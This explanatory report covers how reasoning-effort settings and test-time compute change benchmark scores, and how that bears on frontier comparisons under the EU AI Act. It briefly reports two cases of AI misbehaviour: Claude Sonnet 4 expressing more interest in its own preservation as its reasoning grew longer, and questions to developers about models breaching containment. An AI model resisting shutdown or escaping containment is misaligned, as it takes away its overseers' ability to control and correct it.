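# Which reasoning setting to use when testing whether an AI model reaches the frontier

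## What is being compared when a model is tested against the frontier?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies that supply the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can handle many different tasks and are used in chatbots and coding assistants. Whether a model belongs in the most capable group depends on how it compares with the most advanced existing models, known as the frontier. The comparison is difficult because whoever runs a modern model can often choose how much computation it uses for each answer, and more computation usually improves its scores.

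In an example with invented figures, a company wants to compare its new model, the candidate model, with an established one, the reference model. The reference model has a published score of 70 percent on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a set way of scoring them. At low effort, the candidate writes about a paragraph of working for each question and gets 55 percent right. At maximum effort, the same model writes dozens of pages for each question and gets 71 percent right. The candidate is clearly behind on the first result but level on the second, so a legal duty that applies to models which "match" the frontier would apply only on the second.

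The reference model's 70 percent was also measured at a particular reasoning setting. If its developer ran the benchmark at medium effort, the model might score 80 percent at maximum effort, and the candidate would be behind again.

### What an effort setting changes

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights by training, in which a computer runs the model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights towards values that give better results. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a decimal point. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. An order of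 magnitude is a factor of ten, such as the step from 10^24 to 10^25.

After training, the developer fixes the model's weights and people start to use it. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token it writes takes another round of arithmetic with the weights, so writing 10,000 tokens takes very roughly a hundred times as much computation as writing 100. The computation a trained model uses to produce an answer is called test-time compute, or inference compute.

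In a reasoning mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which lets it work in steps and catch mistakes. An effort setting, such as low, high or max, controls how much of this reasoning the model does per task. Raising it increases test-time compute, and usually the score, without changing the model's weights or training compute. Plotting benchmark score against test-time compute gives the model's score curve, and the single percentage in a launch announcement is one point on that curve.

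### The legal test

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The European Commission's *Recital 111* page reproduces an explanatory paragraph from the front of the Act that uses the same words.

The definition uses the word "recorded", so the frontier is what the leading models have scored in actual tests, not what they could score with unlimited computation. But every score of a reasoning model was obtained at a particular reasoning setting, and the definition does not specify which scores count. They could be the developer's own launch figures, an outside tester's standard run, or the best result anyone has obtained.

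The definition also applies "recorded" only to the most advanced models. For the candidate, it refers simply to "capabilities", which a lawyer could read as everything the weights can do at any available setting, or as whatever a sensible test brings out. Recital 111 slightly supports the wider reading, because it says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. But that sentence seems to concern learning from use in general, so it is a weak basis for a rule about test settings.

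Article 51 uses the definition to classify models. In the text on ai-act-law.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act, a model is classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities (Article 51(1)(a)), or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact (Article 51(1)(b)). The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

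Article 51(2) simplifies the first route by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51(3), the Commission is to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators by delegated act when technical change makes this necessary. A delegated act is a measure that the Commission adopts under a power the law gives it, without going through the full legislative process.

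In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. The European Commission says in its published FAQ that it does not expect providers to notify it of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, or to comply with the safety and security obligations for them, unless it has designated the model. The text of Article 51(1)(a) is broader, because a model trained with less compute could still qualify on its capabilities alone.

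The comparison with the frontier matters when someone disputes what the compute figure implies. If the candidate in the example took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the presumption applies and the company must notify the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the company may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". In its answers to frequent questions, the Commission gives the example of evidence that the model's capabilities do not match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The company therefore has a reason to submit the 55 percent figure.

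If training took only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply. If the Commission still believed the model belonged in the top group, it would have to make the case for designation itself, and the 71 percent would support that case.

The provider bears the burden of proof, which gives the Commission some protection in the first situation, because under Article 52(3) it must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. A low-effort score alone might fail for that reason, but a provider could not know in advance because Article 52 contains no rule about settings. The Commission has also made clear that safety measures generally cannot take a model out of the category, because the provider has to show that the model presents no systemic risk even without them. It is open to argument whether a cap on reasoning effort is such a safety measure or simply a fact about what the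 model can do.

The score matters less for designation than the example suggests. Under Article 51(1)(b), a model can qualify through equivalent capabilities or equivalent impact, and the criteria include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A widely used model could therefore qualify even if it trails on benchmarks at every reasoning setting.

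The closest thing to a standard for choosing among settings is another sentence of recital 111, under which thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This counts against using the 55 percent score if customers can turn the effort up, because the score would then understate what the model does for them. It would also count against using a very high score that took a budget no customer would pay. The recital allows the assessment to take account of how the provider will place the model on the market, which gives some support to considering the settings customers can get. However, recitals guide the reading of EU law without creating duties of their own, and this one leaves much to judgment.

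The recital describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations of capability, according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It also says the threshold is expected to need adjusting, for example because of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Capability gained from longer reasoning after training is another reason to adjust it, though the recital does not list it.

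### What follows from classification

All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Classification adds four duties under Article 55. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
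- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names the risks as loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents. Classification removes open-source providers' exemptions from some paperwork. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

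A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The extra duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition, and a successful challenge lifts them only from the date the Commission accepts it. The Commission may attach conditions for a later reassessment. If the Commission designated the model by decision, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must then give new reasons that have arisen since the decision.

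### The model and the system around it

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is a component that becomes an AI system when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the law regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* page, requires "significant generality" and competence across a wide range of distinct tasks.

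An effort setting belongs partly to the model and partly to the system around it. Training makes long reasoning possible, but a setting in the surrounding software controls how much of it takes place. One firm may build a customer-service assistant on the candidate model and fix the effort at low to save money. Another may build a research tool on the same model and run it at the maximum. The law classifies the model rather than the systems built on it, so an assessor has to reach one verdict for both products instead of testing each as its maker configured it.

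A provider cannot easily escape this by selling the settings as separate products. The Commission counts as one model every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training. It chose this rule for legal certainty, because it currently finds it hard to say which later changes are big enough to make a new model. A fast version and a slower reasoning version that share a pre-training run are therefore the same model, so it would make little sense to classify one and exempt the other.

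The line between model and system is already blurred in another way. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive in designation, and a model usually gets its tools from the system around it. Those applying the Act therefore already have to consider what a model can do once it is equipped with tools, and setting its reasoning effort is arguably a milder case of equipping it.

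### Where enforcement stands

The obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the obligations since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted procedural rules on 20 July 2026 that cover its own model evaluations, including access through APIs (the interfaces other software uses to call a model). Providers commonly let API users choose the effort setting, so a Commission evaluator will probably have to choose one too.

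The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests that week in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She described questions about protection against model theft, the access developers give outside evaluators, and the monitoring of models after release, but neither account mentions test settings.

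By late November the focus was on incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about models breaching containment. On 23 November the panel also discussed the scope of its first work on evaluations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that several civil society groups objected in an open letter that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Verifying evaluation results would require knowing the effort setting, since nobody can reproduce a score without it.

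The review of the 10^25 threshold has moved slowly. In a question-and-answer document available by March 2025, the European Commission said it might change the figure or add further thresholds. That July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states in September. The proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that amended the Act in 2026, left the figure unchanged, and the technology industry group CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that it was outdated.

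In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, while criteria for systemic risk were a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That article summarises a press report on an internal note. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission appears not to have revised the threshold by early December. A higher threshold would take more models out of the presumption, and the Commission would then have to designate the capable ones itself, which would require its own evidence, including test scores.

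The Commission does not appear to have used that power. Article 52(6) requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list seems to be public. The Commission's August notice on enforcement and its November account of the panel's work mention no designation by decision, although one could have been made without appearing in either document.

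## How does computation at answer time raise a score?

A model usually uses more computation on a question by writing more tokens. These can form one long chain of reasoning, separate attempts at the same question, or a longer run of work with tools. These methods raise scores under different conditions, and some depend as much on software outside the model as on its weights.

### What a token costs

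To produce a token, the model multiplies the numbers that represent the text by its weights and adds up the results. Each weight, or parameter, is used in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so only these active parameters count. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for a token and 2 × 10^15 for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

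The rule leaves out attention, the operation through which the model draws on earlier text, and the cost of attention grows with the length of that text. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate the cost of one token in a conventional model as

2 × (parameters + 2 × layers × token dimension × context length)

Here the layers are the successive stages of the network, the token dimension is the number of values that represent each token, and the context length is the number of tokens so far. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a dimension of 8,192, attention adds about a fifth to the computation per token when the context is 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, attention takes nearly twice as much computation as the rest. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses a similar formula with an attention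 term half that size. Under either formula, a very long chain of reasoning takes more computation than its token count suggests, although many newer models use forms of attention that need less.

### Longer reasoning

A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, and many problems have more dependent steps than it can complete in one. Writing the steps down lets the model spread them over many tokens and use the text as working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two numbers.

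At first, people got models to do this by asking for step-by-step answers. Developers now train for it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model R1-Zero started from an ordinary pre-trained model and practised on questions with checkable answers:

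1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question.
2. A program rewards each answer for being correct and for keeping the reasoning and the final answer in their proper places.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

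If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness varies, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare correct answer to a hard question therefore changes the weights more than a routine correct answer to an easy one.

This reward does not favour longer answers, but R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over 10,400 training steps, presumably because attempts in which the model checked its work were right more often. The word "wait" became much more common as the model went back over its steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's score with one answer per problem rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

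The limit on answer length during training also affects the score. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 steps, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), too low a limit cuts off valid reasoning before it reaches an answer, so the model gets no reward for it. But when *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) directly rewarded a small model for longer responses, the model wrote much more without becoming more accurate. Length does little by itself, and a larger budget helps a model that has learned during training how to use it.

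DeepSeek was following OpenAI, which had introduced its reasoning model o1 four months earlier without publishing the method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computation spent on reinforcement learning and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose fairly steadily in both, but the horizontal axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the computation. On such a curve, a model that gains eight points when its reasoning grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens would need 100,000 tokens to gain another eight. OpenAI's headline scores for o1 at launch used the maximum test-time compute unless it stated otherwise.

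One explanation for the logarithmic pattern is that problems vary enormously in how much computation they need, and each tenfold increase in the budget lets the model solve another batch. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues derive the pattern from a mathematical model in which reasoning is a partly random walk through learned skills. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely on a fixed benchmark, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

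### Many attempts at the same question

A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model gets a question right one time in twenty (p = 0.05) and makes fifty attempts (k = 50), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The model therefore has a 92 percent chance of producing at least one right answer.

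Someone still has to find the right answer among the fifty. Picking one at random succeeds 5 percent of the time, the same as a single attempt. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, will probably fail too, because the right answer turns up two or three times on average, while a mistake that the model makes in a fifth of its attempts turns up about ten times. Reaching the full 92 percent requires a perfect checker. A checker that accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in twenty would accept about 2.5 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones, so a random choice among them would be correct about half the time.

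Brown and colleagues measured this gap in 2024, before reasoning models were on the market. They defined coverage as the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts. On competition mathematics, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer by voting or with a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

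Programming tasks have better checkers, because a computer can run the code against tests. The same researchers gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. It solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. But the researchers chose the winning attempts using the benchmark's own grading tests, which a customer with a new fault would not have. For 11.3 percent of the problems, those tests could also give different verdicts on the same code.

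The simple formula is also far off on SWE-bench Lite. With p = 0.159 and k = 250, it predicts success on practically every problem, yet the model solved only 56 percent. The formula applies the average success rate to every question, but success rates differ widely between questions. If a 5 percent average consists of half the questions at 10 percent and half at zero, fifty attempts solve just under half of all the questions. If the model always solves one question in twenty and never solves the others, fifty attempts still solve only 5 percent.

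Failures are correlated in this sense whenever the attempts share a cause, such as a missing fact, an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool. In the same experiments, models from the older Pythia family solved none of a set of competitive programming problems even with 10,000 attempts each. A sound estimate therefore works question by question. If C of N attempts at a question were correct, the chance that k of them drawn at random include a correct one is

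1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

The benchmark score, called pass@k, is the average of this figure over all questions.

OpenAI reported that o1's scores depended on how the final answer was selected. On AIME, the model scored 74 percent with one attempt, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. A vote helps only when the right answer is already the most common one. On the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored about the same with voting (68.4 percent) as with single answers (69.2 percent).

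Running attempts in parallel can also save time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, found that one long chain used fewer tokens than voting, but that voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. For a comparison with the frontier, it matters more that voting and checking take place in software around the model. A score from 1,000 attempts and a scoring function reflects both the model and that software, so a customer who buys access to the model alone may not be able to reproduce it.

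### Search over partial solutions

Search methods score unfinished solutions and continue only the promising ones. This wastes less computation on solutions that went wrong early than waiting until the end of each attempt. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested several of these methods on competition mathematics with a version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained a separate checker to estimate, after each step, how likely the solution was to end correctly.

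In beam search with a budget of 16, for example, the model writes 16 possible first steps. The checker scores them and the software keeps the best four. The model then writes four continuations for each of these, which gives 16 partial solutions again, and the process repeats until the solutions are finished or reach a limit of 40 rounds. In lookahead search, the model writes a few more steps before the checker scores a step, to see where that step leads. Looking k steps ahead multiplies the computation by k + 1.

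Beam search did best on small compute budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse than choosing the best of many complete solutions. Lookahead search generally did worse than the others with the same amount of computation. Snell and colleagues suspected that the search was exploiting errors in the checker, because some of the winning solutions ended in repetitive filler and others were only one or two steps long. Bigger beam searches lowered accuracy on easy questions but helped on fairly hard ones. None of the methods made much progress on the hardest questions.

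They also trained a model to revise its own answers in sequence. This worked slightly better than the same number of independent attempts, although the model changed about 38 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Choosing the best answer from the whole sequence limited the effect of these errors. Easy questions benefited most from revision, while hard questions needed a mixture of revision and independent attempts. By fitting the method to each question's difficulty, the researchers could match a plain best-of-many approach with about a quarter of the computation.

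These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Snell and colleagues had to train special models for revising and checking, because ordinary models did both badly when only prompted to. Reasoning models have since learned to try an approach, check it and abandon it within one chain of text. The choice between refining an answer and starting again, once handled by the surrounding software, is now partly learned by the model, so an ordinary effort setting can affect it.

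### Agents that work for longer

An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to run some code. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model decides what to do next. An agent can use more computation by taking more steps as well as by reasoning more at each step. The results of those steps give the model information it could not have worked out by reasoning alone, such as an error message or the contents of a file.

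Success on long tasks depends heavily on catching mistakes. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, it completes the task without error 37 percent of the time. If it finds and repairs half its mistakes, the figure rises to 61 percent. Time spent on testing and repair can therefore greatly raise the success rate even when the model gets no better at any single step. This fits the rule of thumb in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) that extra test-time compute helps most with tasks that take people a long time, need methodical thought, or have solutions that are easy to verify.

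Several agents can also work in parallel. If they all do the same job and a checker picks the best result, the gain can be calculated as it is for repeated attempts, with each complete run counting as one attempt. Brown and colleagues counted their 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite this way. Alternatively, one agent can divide the job among the others. This shortens the wait and leaves each agent with less text to keep track of, but the total computation is the sum over all the agents, and the result depends on how well the work is divided.

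An effort setting controls only part of the computation a model uses to answer. It may control how much the model reasons at each step, while the surrounding software limits the number of steps, the running time and the number of agents. Two evaluators could both run the same model at "high" and give it very different amounts of computation.

### How an effort setting works

The simplest control is a cap on reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the cap, software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer with what it has. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a less abrupt version, in which the software starts making the end marker more likely at about 95 percent of the cap and forces it at the cap. A cap can only shorten the reasoning, so a model that normally stops after 2,000 tokens will behave the same under a cap of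 8,000 or 80,000.

Stating the limit in the prompt is much less reliable. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave their model a token limit, but it stayed within the limit in only two of five test runs because it could not count its own tokens. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

Developers can also train a model to respond to a label. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with low, medium and high reasoning levels, which the user selects by writing, for example, "Reasoning: low" in the instructions. A higher level makes the reasoning longer on average but does not set a specific number of tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the length of the reasoning hardly changed between low and high on arithmetic. It changed more on logic problems, but still far less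 than it differed between kinds of task.

Labels also mean different things from one company to the next. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with large companies' data, ran each model at every level it offers. Medium runs as high on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while extra-high runs as high on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. An evaluator who selects "medium" for all four therefore runs two of them at high.

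Training for several effort levels also works when the reasoning never appears as text. The model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) reasons in its internal numbers, and its developers trained it with different amounts of this reasoning. With two attempts at each, it solved 21 percent of tasks at low effort, 27 percent at medium and 29.5 percent at high. Counting output tokens would miss the extra computation.

Forced continuation makes a model reason longer than it otherwise would. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 worked examples. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software suppressed the end marker and added "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two letters r in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it reread the question and found three. They call the combination of this method and the token cap budget forcing. It raised the model's score on AIME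 2024 from 50 to 57 percent, a gain of two correct answers on the 30-problem exam. The experiment is better evidence that a simple intervention can control reasoning length than that longer reasoning adds a fixed number of points. Later work has refined the method. For example, *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains a special token to replace "Wait".

Finally, the system can choose the effort itself. Before the model starts, a router decides whether the question needs long reasoning. The router can be a separate program or the model itself. For example, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) shows models a task and asks for the lowest effort level at which they expect to solve it. Early exit instead monitors the reasoning and stops it when more seems unlikely to help. Automatic control saves money on easy questions, but the evaluator does not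 know in advance how much computation the model will use, and so has to record the tokens for each task.

### Why the gains level off

Each mechanism has its own limit. Repeated attempts stop helping when the checker can no longer pick out the rare right answers, and search stops helping when it starts finding answers that the checker wrongly scores highly. Longer reasoning stops helping when the model has nothing useful left to work out. If a question depends on a fact the model never learned, another 10,000 tokens will not supply it, although an agent with a search tool might find it.

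The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once, also sets a hard limit on reasoning length, because the reasoning has to fit inside it along with the question and any tool results. Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model's AIME score levelled off after about six forced continuations, and that suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. When they instead asked the model to use up to 512 reasoning steps, its response overran the window on 12 of the 30 problems and the score dropped sharply. Running several chains in parallel and combining them with a search method raised the score further, though their token counts left out the computation used by the model that guided the search.

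The point at which extra computation stops raising a score depends on the model and method, and better training can move it. Ord observed in 2025 that many techniques reached a plateau that no amount of extra computation could pass, but also that OpenAI had shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. An old model's plateau is therefore only weak evidence that a new model's score will stop rising at the same point.

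Extra reasoning can also help much more with one wording of a question than with another. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on long chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. On the longest chains, raising effort from low to high increased accuracy from 64.5 to 94 percent on the original wording, but only from 53 to 65 percent on logically equivalent versions. A benchmark that uses only one wording could easily overstate the benefit of extra effort.

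### When more reasoning lowers the score

Sometimes more reasoning lowers the score. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one task, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with several irrelevant pieces of mathematics, and has to state how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. In their written reasoning, models repeatedly returned to the irrelevant material, as if everything in the question had to be useful.

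The researchers identified five ways in which longer reasoning went wrong:

- Claude models became increasingly distracted by irrelevant information.
- OpenAI's o-series models resisted distraction but treated simple questions as difficult when the wording resembled a famous problem.
- When models had to predict a number from data, they moved from sensible assumptions to misleading correlations, although a few worked examples largely corrected this.
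- All the models had trouble staying focused on complicated logic puzzles.
- Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own preservation.

In some of the steepest declines, the errors may have caused the longer answers. In one version of the experiment, the researchers let each model answer every question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on the shortest answers to 30 percent on the longest. But a model that starts on the wrong track often writes more because it keeps backtracking. Muennighoff and colleagues offered this explanation when they saw the same pattern after keeping only answers below a certain length. The versions in which the researchers set the reasoning budget are better evidence of cause and effect, and R1's accuracy did not collapse in those. The effect is real, but Gema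 and colleagues did not find it on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

More recent studies cut a chain of reasoning at many points and make the model answer from each. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with six open models on mathematics, science and programming questions. On average, 64.3 percent of the reasoning came after accuracy first reached its measured peak, and final accuracy was 9 points below that peak.

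The 9-point decline probably overstates the harm, because the researchers chose the best point in each chain in hindsight. They took 16 answers at each of about 30 points in a typical chain. If the true accuracy stayed at 50 percent throughout, the highest of 30 such measurements would be near 75 percent by chance. Most chains are less uncertain than that, so the bias is smaller, but some of the apparent decline is probably noise. The finding that much of the reasoning adds nothing is more reliable.

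A similar caution applies to *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that answer questions about images. Stopping each chain the first time it led to a correct answer raised accuracy by nearly 10 percent on average and by up to 21 percent. That rule needs the answer key, so it works like a perfect checker and credits the model if it was right at any point. The paper argues that this was not mostly luck, because models lost a correct answer more often on open questions, where lucky guesses are rare, than on multiple-choice ones. Simply stopping earlier saved tokens but did not prevent these losses.

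Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, measured how accuracy changed with the number of tokens for two open models on 60 AIME problems. The stronger model gained 3.2 points for every additional 500 tokens at the start, but almost nothing after 8,000 tokens. Its accuracy peaked at 55.8 percent with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9 percent with 16,000, a difference of about half a problem. Over the same stretch, they report that 79 answers changed from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. That would be a net loss of 55 right answers on a set of 60 problems, which is hard to reconcile with such a small fall in accuracy. The levelling off is credible, but the decline is less certain.

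More effort does not always raise a current model's score. On *Argo-Bench*, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly lower at high than at medium. Qwen has a shorter context window than the others, so longer reasoning fills it sooner, and all 65 runs that ran out of space were Qwen's. In *PerspectiveGap* (2026), which tests how well models write instructions for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both did best at medium effort, although the test has only 30 scenarios and the differences amounted to about three of them. An evaluator who runs a model only at its top setting will usually record its best score, but has to test the lower settings to be sure.

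## How much does one model's score change with its effort setting?

An evaluator can isolate the effect of effort by running the same model on the same tasks and changing only the effort setting. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, does this for many leading models. Its Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, scientific research, reasoning and factual knowledge into one score.

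GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has five effort settings: low, medium, high, xhigh (extra high) and max. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's index score rises from 43 at low to 57 at max. Over the whole index, the model generated 10.3 million tokens at low and 54.3 million at max, and the average time per task rose from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $1.42 at low and $6.24 at max.

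Going from low to medium effort takes 1.8 times as many tokens and adds 9 points. Going from medium to max triples the token count and adds only 5. If each doubling of tokens added the same number of points, as on the logarithmic curves OpenAI published for o1, medium would score about 48. It scores 52, so returns diminish faster than on a logarithmic curve. Medium is the default, so a tester who doesn't change the setting will record a score 5 points below the model's best.

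Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in the same month, improves more evenly. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives it 38 at low, 43 at medium, 47 at high and 50 at xhigh, but 49 at max. Not all of the tested output comes from Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's software passes requests that trigger a safety filter to an older Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 for its launch, the older models wrote about 4 percent of the output tokens. That is too little to explain the 12-point rise from low to xhigh, though it could affect the one-point difference between xhigh and max.

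Artificial Analysis revised the index several times in 2026, and scores from different versions are not comparable, so the table lists each version separately. The table also includes Claude Opus 5's results on Vibe Code Bench, a set of programming tasks. The testing company Vals AI ran the tests, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported the results. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* of June 2026, which rates models on professional work such as preparing documents. Dashes mark missing figures.

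| Model and benchmark | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max | Output tokens or cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Intelligence Index v5 | 43 | 52 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 10.3, 18.2, 25.6, 32.3 and 54.3 million tokens | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Intelligence Index v5 | 38 | 43 | 47 | 50 | 49 | $4.47 per task at low, $10.85 at xhigh | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, earlier index version | – | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 | – | Artificial Analysis |
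| Claude Fable 5.1, index version at its launch | 58 | – | – | 65 | 66 | 13.1 million tokens at low, 143.7 million at max | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5, Vibe Code Bench (percent) | 76.7 | 82 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5, GDPval-AA (Elo rating) | 1443 | – | 1755 | 1769 | – | – | Artificial Analysis |

### How the gain varies by task

The measured gain from higher effort depends on the choice of tasks. Fable 5.1 gained 8 points between low and max on the index version used at its launch, and 11 on version 5. GPT-6 Astra gained 3 points between medium and max on an earlier version, and 5 on version 5.

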